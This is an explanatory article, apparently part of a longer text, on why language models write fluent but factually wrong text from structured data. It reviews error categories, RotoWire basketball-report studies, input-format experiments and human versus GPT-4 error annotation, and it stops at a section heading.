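# Why language models write fluent but wrong statements about data

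## How a text can be fluent and wrong about its data

Data-to-text generation means writing prose from structured data, such as a weather forecast from a grid of predicted temperatures, a match report from a box score, or a news item from a company's quarterly figures. The data may be a table, a record, a chart or a log, and anyone who has the data can check each claim in the text against it. In the early 1990s, Environment Canada used a system called FoG to write weather forecasts in English and French. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now do this without special preparation. A user can paste in a table, ask for a summary and get a page of good prose.

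Some of the text a language model writes about data may be false. Researchers use the word hallucination for a statement that a model presents as fact although the source data do not support it. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) names descriptions of patient records and analyses of experimental results as uses where very little hallucination is tolerable. Fluency, meaning how grammatical and natural a text is, does not show whether the text is true, because a false sentence can be as fluent as a true one.

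### Four kinds of claim

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Logical Natural Language Generation from Open-Domain Tables*, illustrated the task with a small medal table.

| Nation | Gold | Silver | Bronze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Mexico | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Colombia | 1 | 3 | 0 |

A sentence about this table can restate a cell, compute something from several cells, draw a conclusion from them, or add information that isn't in the table.

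| Kind of claim | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Copied | Canada won 3 gold medals. | Canada won 2 gold medals. |
| Calculated | Colombia won 4 medals in total. | Colombia won 5 medals in total. |
| Inferred | Canada won the most gold medals. | Canada won the most medals. |
| Not in the data | Colombia is the only South American country of the three. | Mexico is the only South American country of the three. |

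The false copied sentence is a copying error because it attaches a real value from the table, Mexico's gold count, to the wrong country. "Colombia won 5 medals" is a calculation error, since 1 + 3 + 0 is 4. "Canada won the most medals" is an inference error, since Canada and Mexico tied with six each. It differs from the true sentence beside it by one missing word, and a reader has to add up six cells to catch it. The table has no column for continents, so a reader can't use it to tell which sentence in the last row is true.

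Other writers use different categories. Chen and colleagues separate sentences that restate the table from sentences that follow logically from it, which puts calculated and inferred claims together. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* divides hallucinations into intrinsic ones, which contradict the data, and extrinsic ones, which add to them. Its example of an intrinsic hallucination is a sentence that is fine except for one digit, giving a team's record as 18–4 when the data list five losses.

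### Writing one token at a time

A language model reads and writes text in tokens: words, parts of words, or groups of one or more digits. Call the source data and the instructions x, and the text y. At each position the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given x and everything written so far. The software picks a token, appends it and runs the model again. The probability of the whole text is therefore a product with one factor per token:

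p(y | x) = ∏ₜ p(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, x)

*Sticking to the Facts* (Tian, Narayan and colleagues, 2019) gives this formula for data-to-text systems, and *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) gives it for current language models.

Take the sentence "Canada won 3 gold medals" and treat each word as a token. After "Canada won", English grammar allows almost any numeral. Suppose the model gives "3" a probability of 0.7 and "2" a probability of 0.2. Software that samples tokens in proportion to their probabilities will then write the false sentence about one time in five. Whichever numeral it picks, "gold" and "medals" follow just as naturally. (Only "1" would disturb the grammar, by requiring "medal".)

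Training works on the same factors. The model's parameters change step by step so as to reduce a loss:

loss = −∑ₜ log p(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, x)

*Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) points out that language models are trained with the same loss as classifiers, applied at every token in the sequence. In training, the earlier tokens always come from the reference text, even where the model would have written something else. So if the model puts its probability on the wrong digit in a count of gold medals, the loss rises only in the term for that digit, and the terms for "gold" and "medals" don't change. In a report of 400 tokens, that is one term in 400, and it has the same weight as the term for "the".

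Training does penalize a model for giving the right digit a low probability. If that probability is only 0.01, the digit's term in the loss is 4.6, compared with 0.05 for a word with a probability of 0.95, so training pushes strongly to correct it. But the loss has no term for whether a sentence is true. *Loss Functions and Metrics in Deep Learning* (2023) lists this as a known limit of token-level losses, which may miss the quality of the sequence as a whole. The loss also ignores the size of an error, because each term depends only on the probability of the correct token. When the correct digit is 3, a model that splits its probability between 3 and 4 can have the same loss as one that splits it between 3 and 9. *Beyond Token-level Supervision* (2025) describes standard training as treating numbers as unrelated labels.

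Several groups have tried to fix this by adding a term for digits to the training loss. Zheng, He and colleagues (2026), in *DEL*, report gains on seven mathematical benchmarks with four older models. They chose not to penalise digits by numerical distance, partly because digits in ordinary text often serve as symbols, such as in dates and addresses. They also acknowledge that better number prediction does not teach a model to add or multiply. They did not test the method on reports about tables, so any benefit there is a guess.

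Writing token by token explains how a wrong digit can remain in a good sentence, but not why the digit is wrong. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out that people also produce one word at a time, and they attribute the errors to what a model can learn from its training text. Models rarely make spelling mistakes because spelling follows recurring patterns, whereas a stranger's birthday follows no pattern. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model's rate of errors is at least roughly twice its rate of mistakes at telling valid statements from invalid ones. They derive from this a rule of thumb that if 20% of birthdays occur exactly once in the training text, the model should be wrong on at least 20% of birthdays after the first stage of training.

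That argument applies most directly to claims that are not in the data. Models also get the other three kinds wrong, even though the answer is in the table or follows from it. In the same work, the model DeepSeek-V3 was asked to count the letter D in "DEEPSEEK" and answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials, even though the word was in the question.

Tian and colleagues propose a more specific mechanism. They conjecture that hallucinations arise when a system chooses a content word from its knowledge of English alone. That knowledge is enough to predict words such as "born" and "is", which form the frame of a sentence, but an occupation has to come from the data. Their example is a Wikipedia infobox for Frank Lino, which contains a birth date, a birthplace and the photo caption "FBI surveillance photo". From this, an older neural system wrote that Lino was "an American criminal defense attorney".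 "Criminal defense attorney" is a very natural English phrase, but Lino was a member of the Bonanno crime family. Their own system wrote only that he "is an American", which is faithful to the data but tells the reader little.

### Templates and neural models

Older systems did not have this problem, because they did not choose their words by probability. A rule-based system fills gaps in sentence patterns, such as "[nation] won [gold] gold medals", from a database. It will wrongly write "Canada won 2 gold medals" only if the database cell is wrong or a programmer has written a bad rule. The Associated Press uses this type of software for stories about company earnings. In January 2015 (the date is from *AP boosts its automated earnings story output*, Roush 2015), the agency was producing more than 3,000 such stories a quarter. An AP editor told White, in *Automated earnings stories multiply*,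 that nearly all the remaining errors came from numbers entered wrongly at the start, and that reporters had made far more errors when they wrote the stories by hand. This is the agency's own account and includes no error counts, but it is believable given how the software works.

Rule-based systems need someone to write the rules for each subject, and their prose tends to be stiff. Neural systems instead learn the mapping from data to text, which makes them more flexible and varied, according to *Leveraging Large Language Models for Building Interpretable Rule-Based Data-to-Text Systems* (2025).

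In *LLM Agents Implement an NLG System from Scratch*, Lango and Dušek (2025) compared a rule-based text generator with two neural systems. Language models wrote the generator in Python, but it ran without any language model. Its input was sets of simple facts such as (Chopin, birthplace, Poland). Six specialists checked the output of all three systems on 100 inputs.

| System | Texts with unsupported facts | Texts with omissions | Texts with awkward or ungrammatical language |
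|---|---|---|---|
| BART, an older model trained on the task | 40% | 25% | 20% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, prompted | 5% | 6% | 22% |
| Rule-based program | 0% | 6% | 19% |

The three systems are nearly level on fluency, but the share of texts with invented facts (last column) ranges from 40% to 0%. A reader could not have told the systems apart by their language alone. Finding no invented facts in 100 texts is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, and some of the programs failed on other datasets, where dates came in a different format.

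### Faithful and accurate are different things

A text is faithful if the source data support everything in it, and accurate if what it says is true in the world. Usually the two go together, but a text can be either one without the other.

In June 2017 the US Geological Survey sent out an automatic alert for a magnitude 6.8 earthquake off Santa Barbara, California, that had happened in 1925. Researchers had been recalculating the earthquake's location, and software wrongly reported their work as a current event. The *Los Angeles Times* had a program, Quakebot, that turned such alerts into news stories, and the paper had to quickly retract the story it produced, according to CBS News' *USGS Embarrassed By Fake Quake Report*. The story matched the alert, but it was false because the alert was wrong.

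The opposite case is a true statement that the data do not support, like the one about Colombia and South America. Thomson and Reiter (2020), in *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems*, describe a harder version. Suppose the data for a basketball game record that the Memphis Grizzlies played at home but do not name the city. "The game was played in Memphis" is almost certainly true, since teams rarely play home games elsewhere, but under a faithfulness standard it is always an error. Thomson and Reiter chose to count only statements that are false in the real world, arguing that this is closer to what users want.

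Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, formalize the distinction between faithfulness and factual correctness. An answer fails on faithfulness if it contains any claim that the reference does not support. It fails on factual correctness only if it contains a claim that contradicts the reference or a specific claim that is untrue. People had labelled 900 answers to general-knowledge questions for factual correctness, and the researchers asked language models to label the same answers. For most combinations of labelling model and answering model, agreement with the human labels improved when the instructions defined errors by factual correctness instead of faithfulness. Since the answers stayed the same, part of an error rate depends on which definition is used.

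The choice between measuring faithfulness to the data and measuring accuracy matters for the newest models. Priyanka, Delbru and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models*, checked texts that two systems had written from the same 110 sets of one to seven facts. T5-large, an older model trained on the task, had a faithfulness failure in 14 texts and got a name, a value or a relation wrong in 10. Nemotron-3-Ultra, a large 2026 model run with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, failed in 9 texts, each time by adding something plausible that was not in the data. Some of these additions may well be true, in which case a count of inaccurate texts would be lower, but nobody has measured by how much.

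### Counting errors

Researchers report error rates in units that can't be converted into one another. Thomson and Reiter's annotators found 418 errors in 21 computer-written basketball stories averaging 289 words, or about 20 errors per story and 6.9 per 100 words. Priyanka and colleagues reported at least one error in 9 of 110 texts by Nemotron-3-Ultra, about 8%. An average of 20 errors per story can't be meaningfully compared with a share of texts containing errors, and the basketball stories are also far longer.

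Very different sets of reports can also have the same average number of errors. Ten reports average one error each whether every report has one or a single report has all ten, but the share of reports with an error is 100% in the first case and 10% in the second. It can also be hard to decide what counts as one error. If "Canada won 2 gold, 3 silver and 1 bronze" gives Mexico's results, it has either three wrong numbers or one wrong name. Thomson and Reiter told annotators to choose the reading with the fewest mistakes, so this sentence would count as one error.

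Even a small error rate per claim makes an error likely somewhere in a long report. If a report makes 40 claims, each with an independent 2% chance of being wrong, the chance that all 40 are right is 0.98⁴⁰, or about 0.45. About 55% of such reports therefore contain at least one error, although 98% of the claims are correct. For 95% of the reports to be fully right, the error rate per claim would have to fall to about 0.13%, or one claim in 780.

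The formula roughly matches the measured effect of length in at least one case. Using a model judge (a language model that grades another model's text), Priyanka and colleagues found faithfulness failures in 8% of T5-large's texts about one or two facts and in 26% of its texts about four or more. If each fact independently had a 5% chance of being wrong, errors would appear in 5% to 10% of the short texts and in 19% to 30% of texts with four to seven facts.

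The formula doesn't account for errors having common causes. Suppose a model confuses the gold and silver columns of the medal table. Every gold and silver count it copies is then wrong, and so is any claim about who won the most gold, while the totals are still correct. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues argue in *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) that this is typical of language models. In their account, after a wrong choice at an important point, later tokens fit the mistake and the text stays coherent. They built the argument from other people's findings and have not tested it as a whole.

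Priyanka and colleagues' counts also suggest that failures cluster in the same texts. Their judge checked each of T5-large's 1,862 texts for unsupported facts, wrong names or values, and wrong relations. Between 10% and 13% of the texts failed each check. If the failures were independent, about three texts would have failed all three checks, but 146 did. The comparison overstates the clustering somewhat, because one bad phrase can fail several checks at once, and only about half of the texts that this judge flagged in a hand-checked sample had a real failure. These problems are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

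With an error rate of 2% per claim, the chance that a 40-claim report contains an error can depend heavily on how the errors cluster. If every report with an error were wrong in all 40 claims, only 2% of reports would contain an error. If no report had more than one error, 80% would.

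## Basketball reports checked fact by fact

Much of what researchers know about errors in longer texts comes from reports on basketball games. Every game in the NBA, the top North American league, produces a box score, a table of each player's and team's points, rebounds (catches after missed shots), assists (passes that lead to baskets) and other statistics. A report on the game contains figures from this table, calculations based on them and conclusions, so it can contain every kind of error in the medal example.

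### The RotoWire task

In *Challenges in Data-to-Document Generation*, Wiseman, Shieber and Rush (2017) set the task of writing a game report from a box score. They collected about 4,900 reports by professional writers for RotoWire, a service for fantasy basketball fans, and paired each report with the game's statistics. A report averages 337 words and a game has 628 data entries, so the writer has to leave most of them out. Texts in the datasets most used until then averaged fewer than 30 words.

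The neural systems in this experiment could copy values from the data. At each position, they computed the probability that the next word was a copied value, and a probability for each entry it might come from. Copying makes it likely that a number in the report appears somewhere in the box score, but it doesn't ensure that the number belongs to the player or team the sentence describes.

One report, on a game between the Utah Jazz and the Houston Rockets, opens with a 117–91 win for the Jazz and gives both teams the same win-loss record. A few sentences later, the Rockets "out-rebound the Rockets 49 - 49", which helps them win at home. The report also names James Harden, a Rockets player, as one of the Jazz's two leaders. It uses basketball idiom correctly throughout, including "19 percent from deep" for long-range shooting.

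Wiseman and colleagues scored whole sets of reports by training another program to extract facts such as (Miami Heat, points, 95) from the text and checking each one against the data. About 72% of the facts extracted from the best neural system's reports matched, compared with 99% for a simple template system. The extraction program makes mistakes, since only 92% of the facts it found in human-written reports matched.

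The 99% overstates the template system's accuracy. The system filled in one sentence about the result and six about the top scorers. It then ended every report by claiming that one team would next play at home against the Dallas Mavericks and the other would travel to play the Bulls. This was nearly always false, but the box score doesn't list the next game, so the invented fixtures didn't lower the system's score.

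### Three annotators per text

The extraction program misses many other errors. In 2020, Thomson and Reiter ran an extended version of it on reports that people had checked by hand. It caught 34% of the wrong numbers and 39% of the wrong names, and it could not detect any other kind of error. They proposed judging cheaper methods against hand-checking.

In Thomson and Reiter's protocol, three people separately mark every error in a text, assign it to a category and write down the correction. They recruited these annotators on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. To qualify, candidates had to find at least 70% of the known errors in a test text. Of 18 candidates, ten made no effort, four tried but failed, and four passed. One of those who passed took no further work, and the other three all regularly played or watched basketball.

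Three annotators checked each report. Each was paid $8 for about 25 minutes of work, so a report cost $28.80 with Amazon's 20% fee. A researcher then spent half an hour merging the three sets of marks. A passage counts as an error if at least two annotators marked it.

Later work suggests that the resulting error lists are reliable. Thomson, Reiter and Sundararajan (2023), in *Evaluating factual accuracy in complex data-to-text*, used a larger set of 90 reports and asked four people to recheck the 796 errors on which the original annotators had not agreed exactly. All four confirmed 88% of them. A single annotator found 82% to 87% of the errors, while any two together found more than 95%.

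### Twelve errors in five sentences

Thomson and Reiter illustrate their categories with a short report on a real game between the Memphis Grizzlies and the Phoenix Suns in November 2014. The report has twelve errors in about 70 words. They assembled it from the output of several systems and adjusted it by hand, so it doesn't show how often such errors occur.

| Wording in the report | Category | Correction |
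|---|---|---|
| Grizzlies' record of 5 wins and "2" losses | Number | 0 losses |
| "Monday" | Name | Wednesday |
| "Talking Stick Resort Arena" | Name | US Airways Center |
| Grizzlies had a "strong" first half | Word | They did not play well in it |
| Grizzlies "out-scored" the Suns in that half | Word | The Suns scored more |
| "59" points for the Grizzlies in that half | Number | 46 |
| "42" points for the Suns in that half | Number | 52 |
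| Marc Gasol's 18 points, "leading" the Grizzlies | Word | Mike Conley led them with 24 |
| "Isaiah Thomas added 15 points" | Context | Thomas played for the Suns |
| Thomas is "averaging 19 points on the season so far" | Not checkable | None |
| Suns' next game is "on the road" | Word | At home |
| The next opponent is the "Boston Celtics" | Name | Sacramento Kings |

The sixth category, "other", is for anything that fits nowhere else, such as nonsense. Days of the week count as names.

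The report gives the correct winner, final score and points for both players. Four of the errors are in the sentence about the first half. The systems' data gave the points for each quarter but not for each half, so finding the half-time score meant adding the first two quarters for each team. The report puts the Grizzlies 17 points ahead at half-time, but they were six behind.

The error in the sentence about Isaiah Thomas is the hardest to catch by looking up facts, because he did score 15 points, as listed in the box score. But the sentence follows one about Marc Gasol, a Grizzlies player, so the word "added" wrongly implies that Thomas also scored for the Grizzlies.

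### What the systems got wrong

In 2020, the annotators checked seven reports from each of three neural systems, one by Wiseman and colleagues and two later ones from 2019 and 2020. The 418 errors in these 21 reports divide as follows.

| Category | Errors |
|---|---|
| Number | 184 |
| Name | 105 |
| Word | 80 |
| Context | 19 |
| Not checkable | 6 |
| Other | 3 |
| No majority for any category | 21 |

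The counts of name and number errors are more reliable than the count of word errors. All three annotators agreed on 75 of the 105 name errors and 124 of the 184 number errors, but on only 29 of the 80 word errors.

Reiter and Thomson (2020), in *Shared Task on Evaluating Accuracy*, add that even the best of these reports had seven errors. Thomson and Reiter estimate that publishable sports stories must have fewer than one error per story, and preferably no more than one in every ten stories. For medical reports that support treatment decisions, they suggest fewer than one error per thousand reports.

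*Generation Challenges* (Thomson and Reiter, 2021) describes the errors in a larger set of 60 reports, 20 from each of the same three systems. The annotators found 474 number errors, 334 word errors and 317 name errors. With the smaller categories included, the reports again averaged about 20 errors each.

Some of the wrong numbers were copying errors, such as giving a player 20 points when the box score lists 10. Others were calculation errors, such as a wrong half-time score. Thomson and Reiter write that both types were common but give no separate counts. At least 26 errors involved ordinal numbers. These often described runs of games, such as a team's third straight win, and such claims need results from earlier games.

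The systems misused "double-double" 23 times in 60 reports, more than any other word with an exact meaning. A player has a double-double when exactly two of his five main totals (points, rebounds, assists, steals and blocks) reach ten. With three, it's a triple-double. A programmer could write this test in one line of code. The word appeared in thousands of the human-written reports the systems were trained on, usually near large numbers, but that was apparently not enough for them to learn the rule.

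The word "led" accounted for 40 errors. Its meaning is looser, since a player with 25 points and nothing else leads in scoring, but a teammate with 22 points, 10 rebounds and 10 assists arguably had the better game. The annotators sometimes disagreed about such cases, but they all agreed that "led" was wrong in most of the 40. To use the word correctly, a system has to compare a player with everyone else on the team, not just copy a value from the player's own row.

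Most of the name errors had a different cause. Of these 317 errors, 162 were wrong teams, 128 were wrong days of the week, and only 21 were wrong players. Human writers usually end with the team's next game, and the systems learned to do the same. Their data did not include the schedule, so they guessed the opponent and the day, and were usually wrong. This is why name errors rose sharply in the last tenth of the reports. Other kinds of error were no more frequent near the end of a report than near the beginning, so the systems did not generally get worse as they wrote.

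Newer designs reduced some types of error but not others. In the full set of 90 reports, Thomson and colleagues found an average of 24.3 errors per report for the 2017 system, 18.8 for the 2019 system and 16.8 for the 2020 system. Between the oldest and newest systems, number errors fell from 10.3 to 4.7 per report, while context errors rose from 0.2 to 1.1. The newest system processes each player's statistics as a group, which may help it match numbers to the right player but not choose when to mention him.

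### Errors in human-written reports

The same study also measured how often people make such mistakes. Thomson and colleagues took 40 of the human-written RotoWire reports and planted 355 false statements in them to keep the annotators alert. The annotators found 94% of the planted errors. They also found 63 errors made by the original writers, or 1.58 per report, excluding claims they could not check. On the same basis, the three systems averaged 16 to 23 errors per report.

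Some human errors look like the machines' errors. One writer credited a player with 43 minutes on court instead of 34, and in the same report called a player's 28 points a "game-high" when an opponent had scored 36. Other writers seem to have read a number from the neighbouring row or column.

Human writers made 3.25 claims per report that the annotators could not check, compared with about one for the systems. The writers knew things that were not in the box score, but the systems trained on their reports did not. A system that closely imitates these reports will therefore write sentences it has no data for, and the clearest examples are the forecasts of the next game.

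### The same game in three formats

The systems up to 2020 had learned the task from RotoWire reports alone. *Input Matters* (Sundararajan, Sripada and Reiter, 2025) tested two general-purpose language models released in 2024, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. The models received the play-by-play log instead of a box score, and had to write a 450-word report from it. The log lists more than 450 events, such as shots, fouls and substitutions.

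The 30 games took place in December 2024 and January 2025, after the release of both models, so neither could have seen reports about them in training. The researchers gave each model every game in three formats:

- Plain text is the log much as a basketball statistics website publishes it. One event reads "L. James makes 3-pt jump shot from 25 ft", followed by the score.
- Rows split each event into columns for the team, the player, the type of shot, its outcome, its distance and so on.
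- JSON, a common format for exchanging data between programs, holds the same details as labelled fields, some nested inside others.

That made 180 reports, in which one of the researchers marked 3,312 errors. The averages per 100 words were:

| Format | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| JSON | 2.17 | 2.14 |
| Rows | 3.20 | 2.92 |
| Plain text | 7.05 | 6.04 |

With JSON, the two models made 65% to 69% fewer errors than with plain text. JSON was also by far the longest input, at 70,000 to 80,000 tokens a game compared with 13,000 for the plain log, so a longer input did not hurt here. Even so, all 180 reports contained errors, and the best had about one per 100 words.

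The structured formats might have done better because they contained more information. The running score can't be the reason, because all three formats gave it throughout. But the plain log abbreviates first names, while the rows and JSON spell them out, state the team and the period with every event, and attach a team's name to each score. The log gives the score only as "127–125", and the model must work out from the column headings which number belongs to which team.

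The gap of 3 to 4 errors per 100 words between plain text and rows therefore reflects both a clearer layout and some added content. Rows and JSON contain nearly the same fields, so comparing them is a better test of format alone. The gap between them is much smaller, at 0.8 to 1.0 errors per 100 words, but still statistically significant for both models.

The plain log abbreviates first names. A report Qwen wrote from it credited a shot by Fred VanVleet to Frank Ntilikina, and a shot by Cam Whitmore to Christian Wood. Neither Ntilikina nor Wood was playing in the NBA that season. Both wrong names have the right first initial, which fits Sundararajan and colleagues' suggestion that the abbreviations were one cause. The abbreviations can't be the whole cause, because the log gives surnames. In another game, both models credited LeBron James with baskets scored by a less famous teammate, Knecht.

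Llama made about twice as many number errors as Qwen, partly because it wrote 8 to 12 numbers for each quarter, compared with Qwen's 5 or 6. Llama also sometimes added up players' points, though the instructions said not to. In one report, it gave two Lakers stars a combined 63 points when they had 77, and it had a player "tie the game at 130-129" when the real score was 123–123.

Both models often used the wrong word for an event, such as calling a jump shot a layup (a shot from right beside the basket). This happened even with JSON, where the type of shot has its own field. The earlier problem with "double-double" also persisted. Qwen, given the data as rows, used the term for a game in which James had a triple-double.

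The error count includes opinions that the log does not support, such as calling a play a "pivotal moment". These make up 7% of Llama's errors and 16% of Qwen's. The models were partly following their instructions, which asked for an engaging report that conveyed why the key moments mattered. The researcher who marked the reports also expected structured data to do better. A second annotator checked nine reports, and both annotators marked 151 of the 188 errors that either found. Bias in the marking could shift the averages a little but is unlikely to produce a threefold difference.

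### Have the reports become more accurate?

The 2020 reports had about 6.9 errors per 100 words. That is about three times the rate with JSON and only slightly more than the rate with plain text, but the two studies measured different things, so these differences don't show how much the error rate has fallen.

In 2020 the systems worked from a box score, which already contains each player's totals. The 2025 systems worked from a play-by-play log of several hundred events and had to find the important ones, which probably made their task harder. But the older reports packed more facts into each sentence. A typical one lists a player's shots as "9-17 FG, 3-7 3Pt, 3-3 FT", which contains six numbers that could be wrong. A count of errors per 100 words doesn't adjust for how many claims those words contain. The 2025 instructions also called for a flowing narrative without outside assumptions,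 which should have discouraged guesses about the next game.

The marking also differed, because in 2020 an error counted if at least two of three annotators marked it, while in 2025 a single annotator decided. If that annotator missed errors as often as a single annotator did in the earlier work, the true rate with JSON would be about 2.6 errors per 100 words instead of 2.2. This correction is too small to close the gap. It may not be needed, because the 2025 annotators spent 30 to 60 minutes on each report, about twice as long as those in 2020.

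General-purpose models given well-organised data very probably make fewer errors than the older systems, but the size of the improvement is uncertain. They still far exceed Thomson and Reiter's limit of one error per story. At the models' average report lengths, the JSON error rates amount to roughly 9 errors per report for Llama and 11 for Qwen.

*Tree-of-Text* (Chiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) returned to box scores and reported much lower error counts. It used GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, on an extended version of the RotoWire data. In its method, the model chooses operations such as selecting, filtering or sorting rows, and a program carries them out. The model then describes each resulting small table and merges the descriptions into a report. Three annotators counted the facts that contradicted the tables in reports on ten games. Reports produced with this method averaged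 0.44 such facts, the same as human-written reports, compared with 2.11 when the model simply reasoned step by step before writing.

That would make a small model as accurate as professional writers. But Thomson and colleagues' annotators had found 1.58 errors in the average human-written report, more than three times as many, so Chiang and colleagues' annotators were probably counting less strictly. They also recorded only 9 to 15 correct facts per report, while an automatic extractor found 35 to 49 in reports by the same model. The ranking of the methods may still hold, since the same people judged all of them, but the claim that the model matches human writers is much weaker.

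Nobody seems to have repeated the three-format experiment with models from 2026. The closest evidence on newer models comes from *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (Santillana, 2026), in which six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, explained strategic decisions in Formula 1 races from timing data. The data supported 82% to 90% of the claims they made in English. The rest either contradicted the data or could not be verified from it.

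A language model extracted those claims, and no person checked the scores. With a simpler rule-based extractor, the figure for GPT-5.4-mini was 64% instead of 82%, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. In one published example, GPT-5.4-mini wrote that George Russell made his pit stop before Max Verstappen, but then listed Verstappen's stop on lap 12 and Russell's on lap 13. The automatic check confirmed both lap numbers but had no category for who stopped first.

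## Weather, hockey, phone and health data from public feeds

Basketball reports are long and full of statistics, so the error rates found in them may not apply to other kinds of text. Kasner and Dušek (2024), in *Beyond Traditional Benchmarks*, tested language models on shorter texts about five subjects.

### Fresh data from five sources

Kasner and Dušek wrote Quintd, a tool that downloads records from public services. They used it between November 2023 and January 2024 and kept 100 test records for each subject.

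| Subject | Data | Text to write |
|---|---|---|
| Weather | Predicted conditions every few hours for a randomly chosen town | Five-day forecast |
| Ice hockey | Teams and goals per period for one game | Game summary |
| Phones | Specifications of one phone from the website GSMArena | Product description |
| Health | One country's Covid-19 or life expectancy figures over time | Chart caption |
| General facts | 2 to 10 facts about a company, country, film or person from the database Wikidata | Short description |

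Published test sets often end up in training data, so a model may have been trained on the expected answers. These records came without human-written texts, so there were no answers to memorise. The weather and hockey data were also new, since the forecasts date from 3 January 2024 and the games from late November 2023. The training data could still have included some of the other facts, such as the specifications of a phone from 2014.

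Three of the models, Llama 2, Mistral and Zephyr, were open, meaning anyone could download and run them. Each had 7 billion parameters, which is small for a language model. Kasner and Dušek added OpenAI's GPT-3.5 for comparison. They gave all four models the same instructions, to write a short, neutral paragraph and not to add anything that was not in the data.

People and GPT-4 then separately marked the wrong words in each text, using four categories that are broader than Thomson and Reiter's. To explain them, Kasner and Dušek use the example of a phone that comes in black, blue and grey and has a 320×240 display. A "320x320 display" is incorrect, and "produced in Finland" is not checkable. "Available in black color" is misleading because it leaves out the other colours. The last category, "other", covers problems such as a pointless remark about the data being incomplete.

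The human annotators were 100 people from Prolific, a website for paid online studies. Each marked 20 of the experiment's 2,000 texts, so only one person checked each text. The median annotator took 47 minutes in total, or less than two and a half minutes per text. Kasner and Dušek selected them by language and approval record. They probably missed more errors than the basketball annotators, who had to pass a test on known errors.

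### More than three errors per text

People found at least one error in 76% of Zephyr's texts, 81% of Mistral's, 86% of Llama 2's and 61% of GPT-3.5's. GPT-4 found errors in 89% to 94% of the open models' texts and 76% of GPT-3.5's. The average number of errors per text depended heavily on the subject.

| Subject | Open models, marked by people | Open models, marked by GPT-4 | GPT-3.5, marked by people | GPT-3.5, marked by GPT-4 |
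|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 7.7 | 9.1 | 2.6 | 5.0 |
| Ice hockey | 2.3 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Phones | 1.9 | 3.2 | 1.4 | 3.4 |
| Health | 2.6 | 3.1 | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| General facts | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The open models made more than eight errors per weather forecast, averaged over both methods of marking. The forecasts were the longest texts, but length explains only part of this. By the human count, the forecasts had 4.7 errors per 100 tokens, compared with 1.5 in the phone descriptions, which were not much shorter. Writing a forecast requires finding highs, lows and changes in several readings a day and condensing them into a few sentences, whereas a phone description mostly restates single values.

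The errors were different in the descriptions of general facts, where people found about nine times as many uncheckable statements as incorrect ones. Given only a few facts, the models added others. For example, Llama 2 gave a founding year and a headquarters for the company Driven Brands, and GPT-4 marked both as missing from the data.

The small models badly misread even the short record of one hockey game. HC Norilsk won 5–1 away at Kristall Saratov. Llama 2 wrote that Saratov "won the game with a final score of 1-5" and had led throughout. Zephyr gave the result as 5–0 and, two sentences later, as 5–1. Mistral wrote that Saratov won 1–0 and then that Norilsk won 3–1. Only GPT-3.5 got the result and the goals in each period right.

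| Team | First period | Second period | Third period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kristall Saratov | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| HC Norilsk | 2 | 3 | 0 |

Mistral reported the scores of the three periods as 0–0, 2–3 and 1–0. All of these numbers are in the data, but only the third score is correct. The 0 and 0 are Saratov's goals in the first two periods, and the 2 and 3 are Norilsk's. The data list all of one team's goals before the other's, and Mistral seems to have paired numbers along the rows instead of down the columns.

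### Units, stray fields and long inputs

Before the main test, Kasner and Dušek tried their setup on a separate set of records and changed the data where the models had trouble. They did not measure how much each change helped, so these findings are practical advice rather than experimental results.

When the data did not include a unit, the models guessed one. The guess was usually right for temperatures, since a value of 25 in a weather record is rarely in Fahrenheit. Wind speed is harder to guess because a value of 10 could plausibly mean metres per second, which is a fresh breeze, or kilometres per hour, which is a light one. Kasner and Dušek therefore added the missing units. Field names that a person could understand needed no extra explanation.

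The models also included details that no reader would want, such as identification numbers, timestamps and file names. Any field in the input could appear in the text, so Kasner and Dušek removed the irrelevant fields by hand.

Some records were longer than 10,000 or even 20,000 tokens, partly because the open models split every number into single digits. To save memory, Kasner and Dušek thinned out the weather and health data to about 8,000 tokens. Even at that length, the records left no room for a worked example, which often helps a model with an unfamiliar task. When they included only an example's text, without its data, the models copied names from it into their own texts.

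The researchers also found and fixed bugs in their own software, including one that cut off part of the input without warning. A model that receives half a table can still write a fluent summary, so the problem may not be visible in the output.

The texts contained many errors even though Kasner and Dušek had stressed accuracy in their instructions to the models.

### People and GPT-4 marked different words

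People and GPT-4 each marked about 21% of words as wrong, but only about 6% of words were marked by both. If both had marked words at random at that rate, they would have overlapped on about 4%. The correlation between their marks was 0.26 for single words, 0.52 for the number of errors in a text and 0.93 for the averages by subject. The study is therefore much better evidence for differences between subjects, such as forecasts having more errors than phone descriptions, than for which words in a forecast are wrong.

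GPT-4 and the human annotators disagreed most about the phone descriptions. GPT-4 marked an incorrect fact in 86% to 91% of those written by the open models, while people marked one in 22% to 38%. The hurried annotators may have missed some errors, but GPT-4 also marked correct statements as wrong. In the health data, life expectancy in Djibouti was 62.3049 years in 2021. GPT-4 accepted this figure in Llama 2's caption but marked "62.3 years" in Mistral's as incorrect, apparently because it was rounded.

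The problem remains even with better annotators. Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) compared newer models with experts and skilled crowdworkers. *How (Not) to Find Errors in LLM Outputs* (Dušek, 2026) reports that, for both the models and the people, only about half of the marked passages were correct.

### Newer models on the same records

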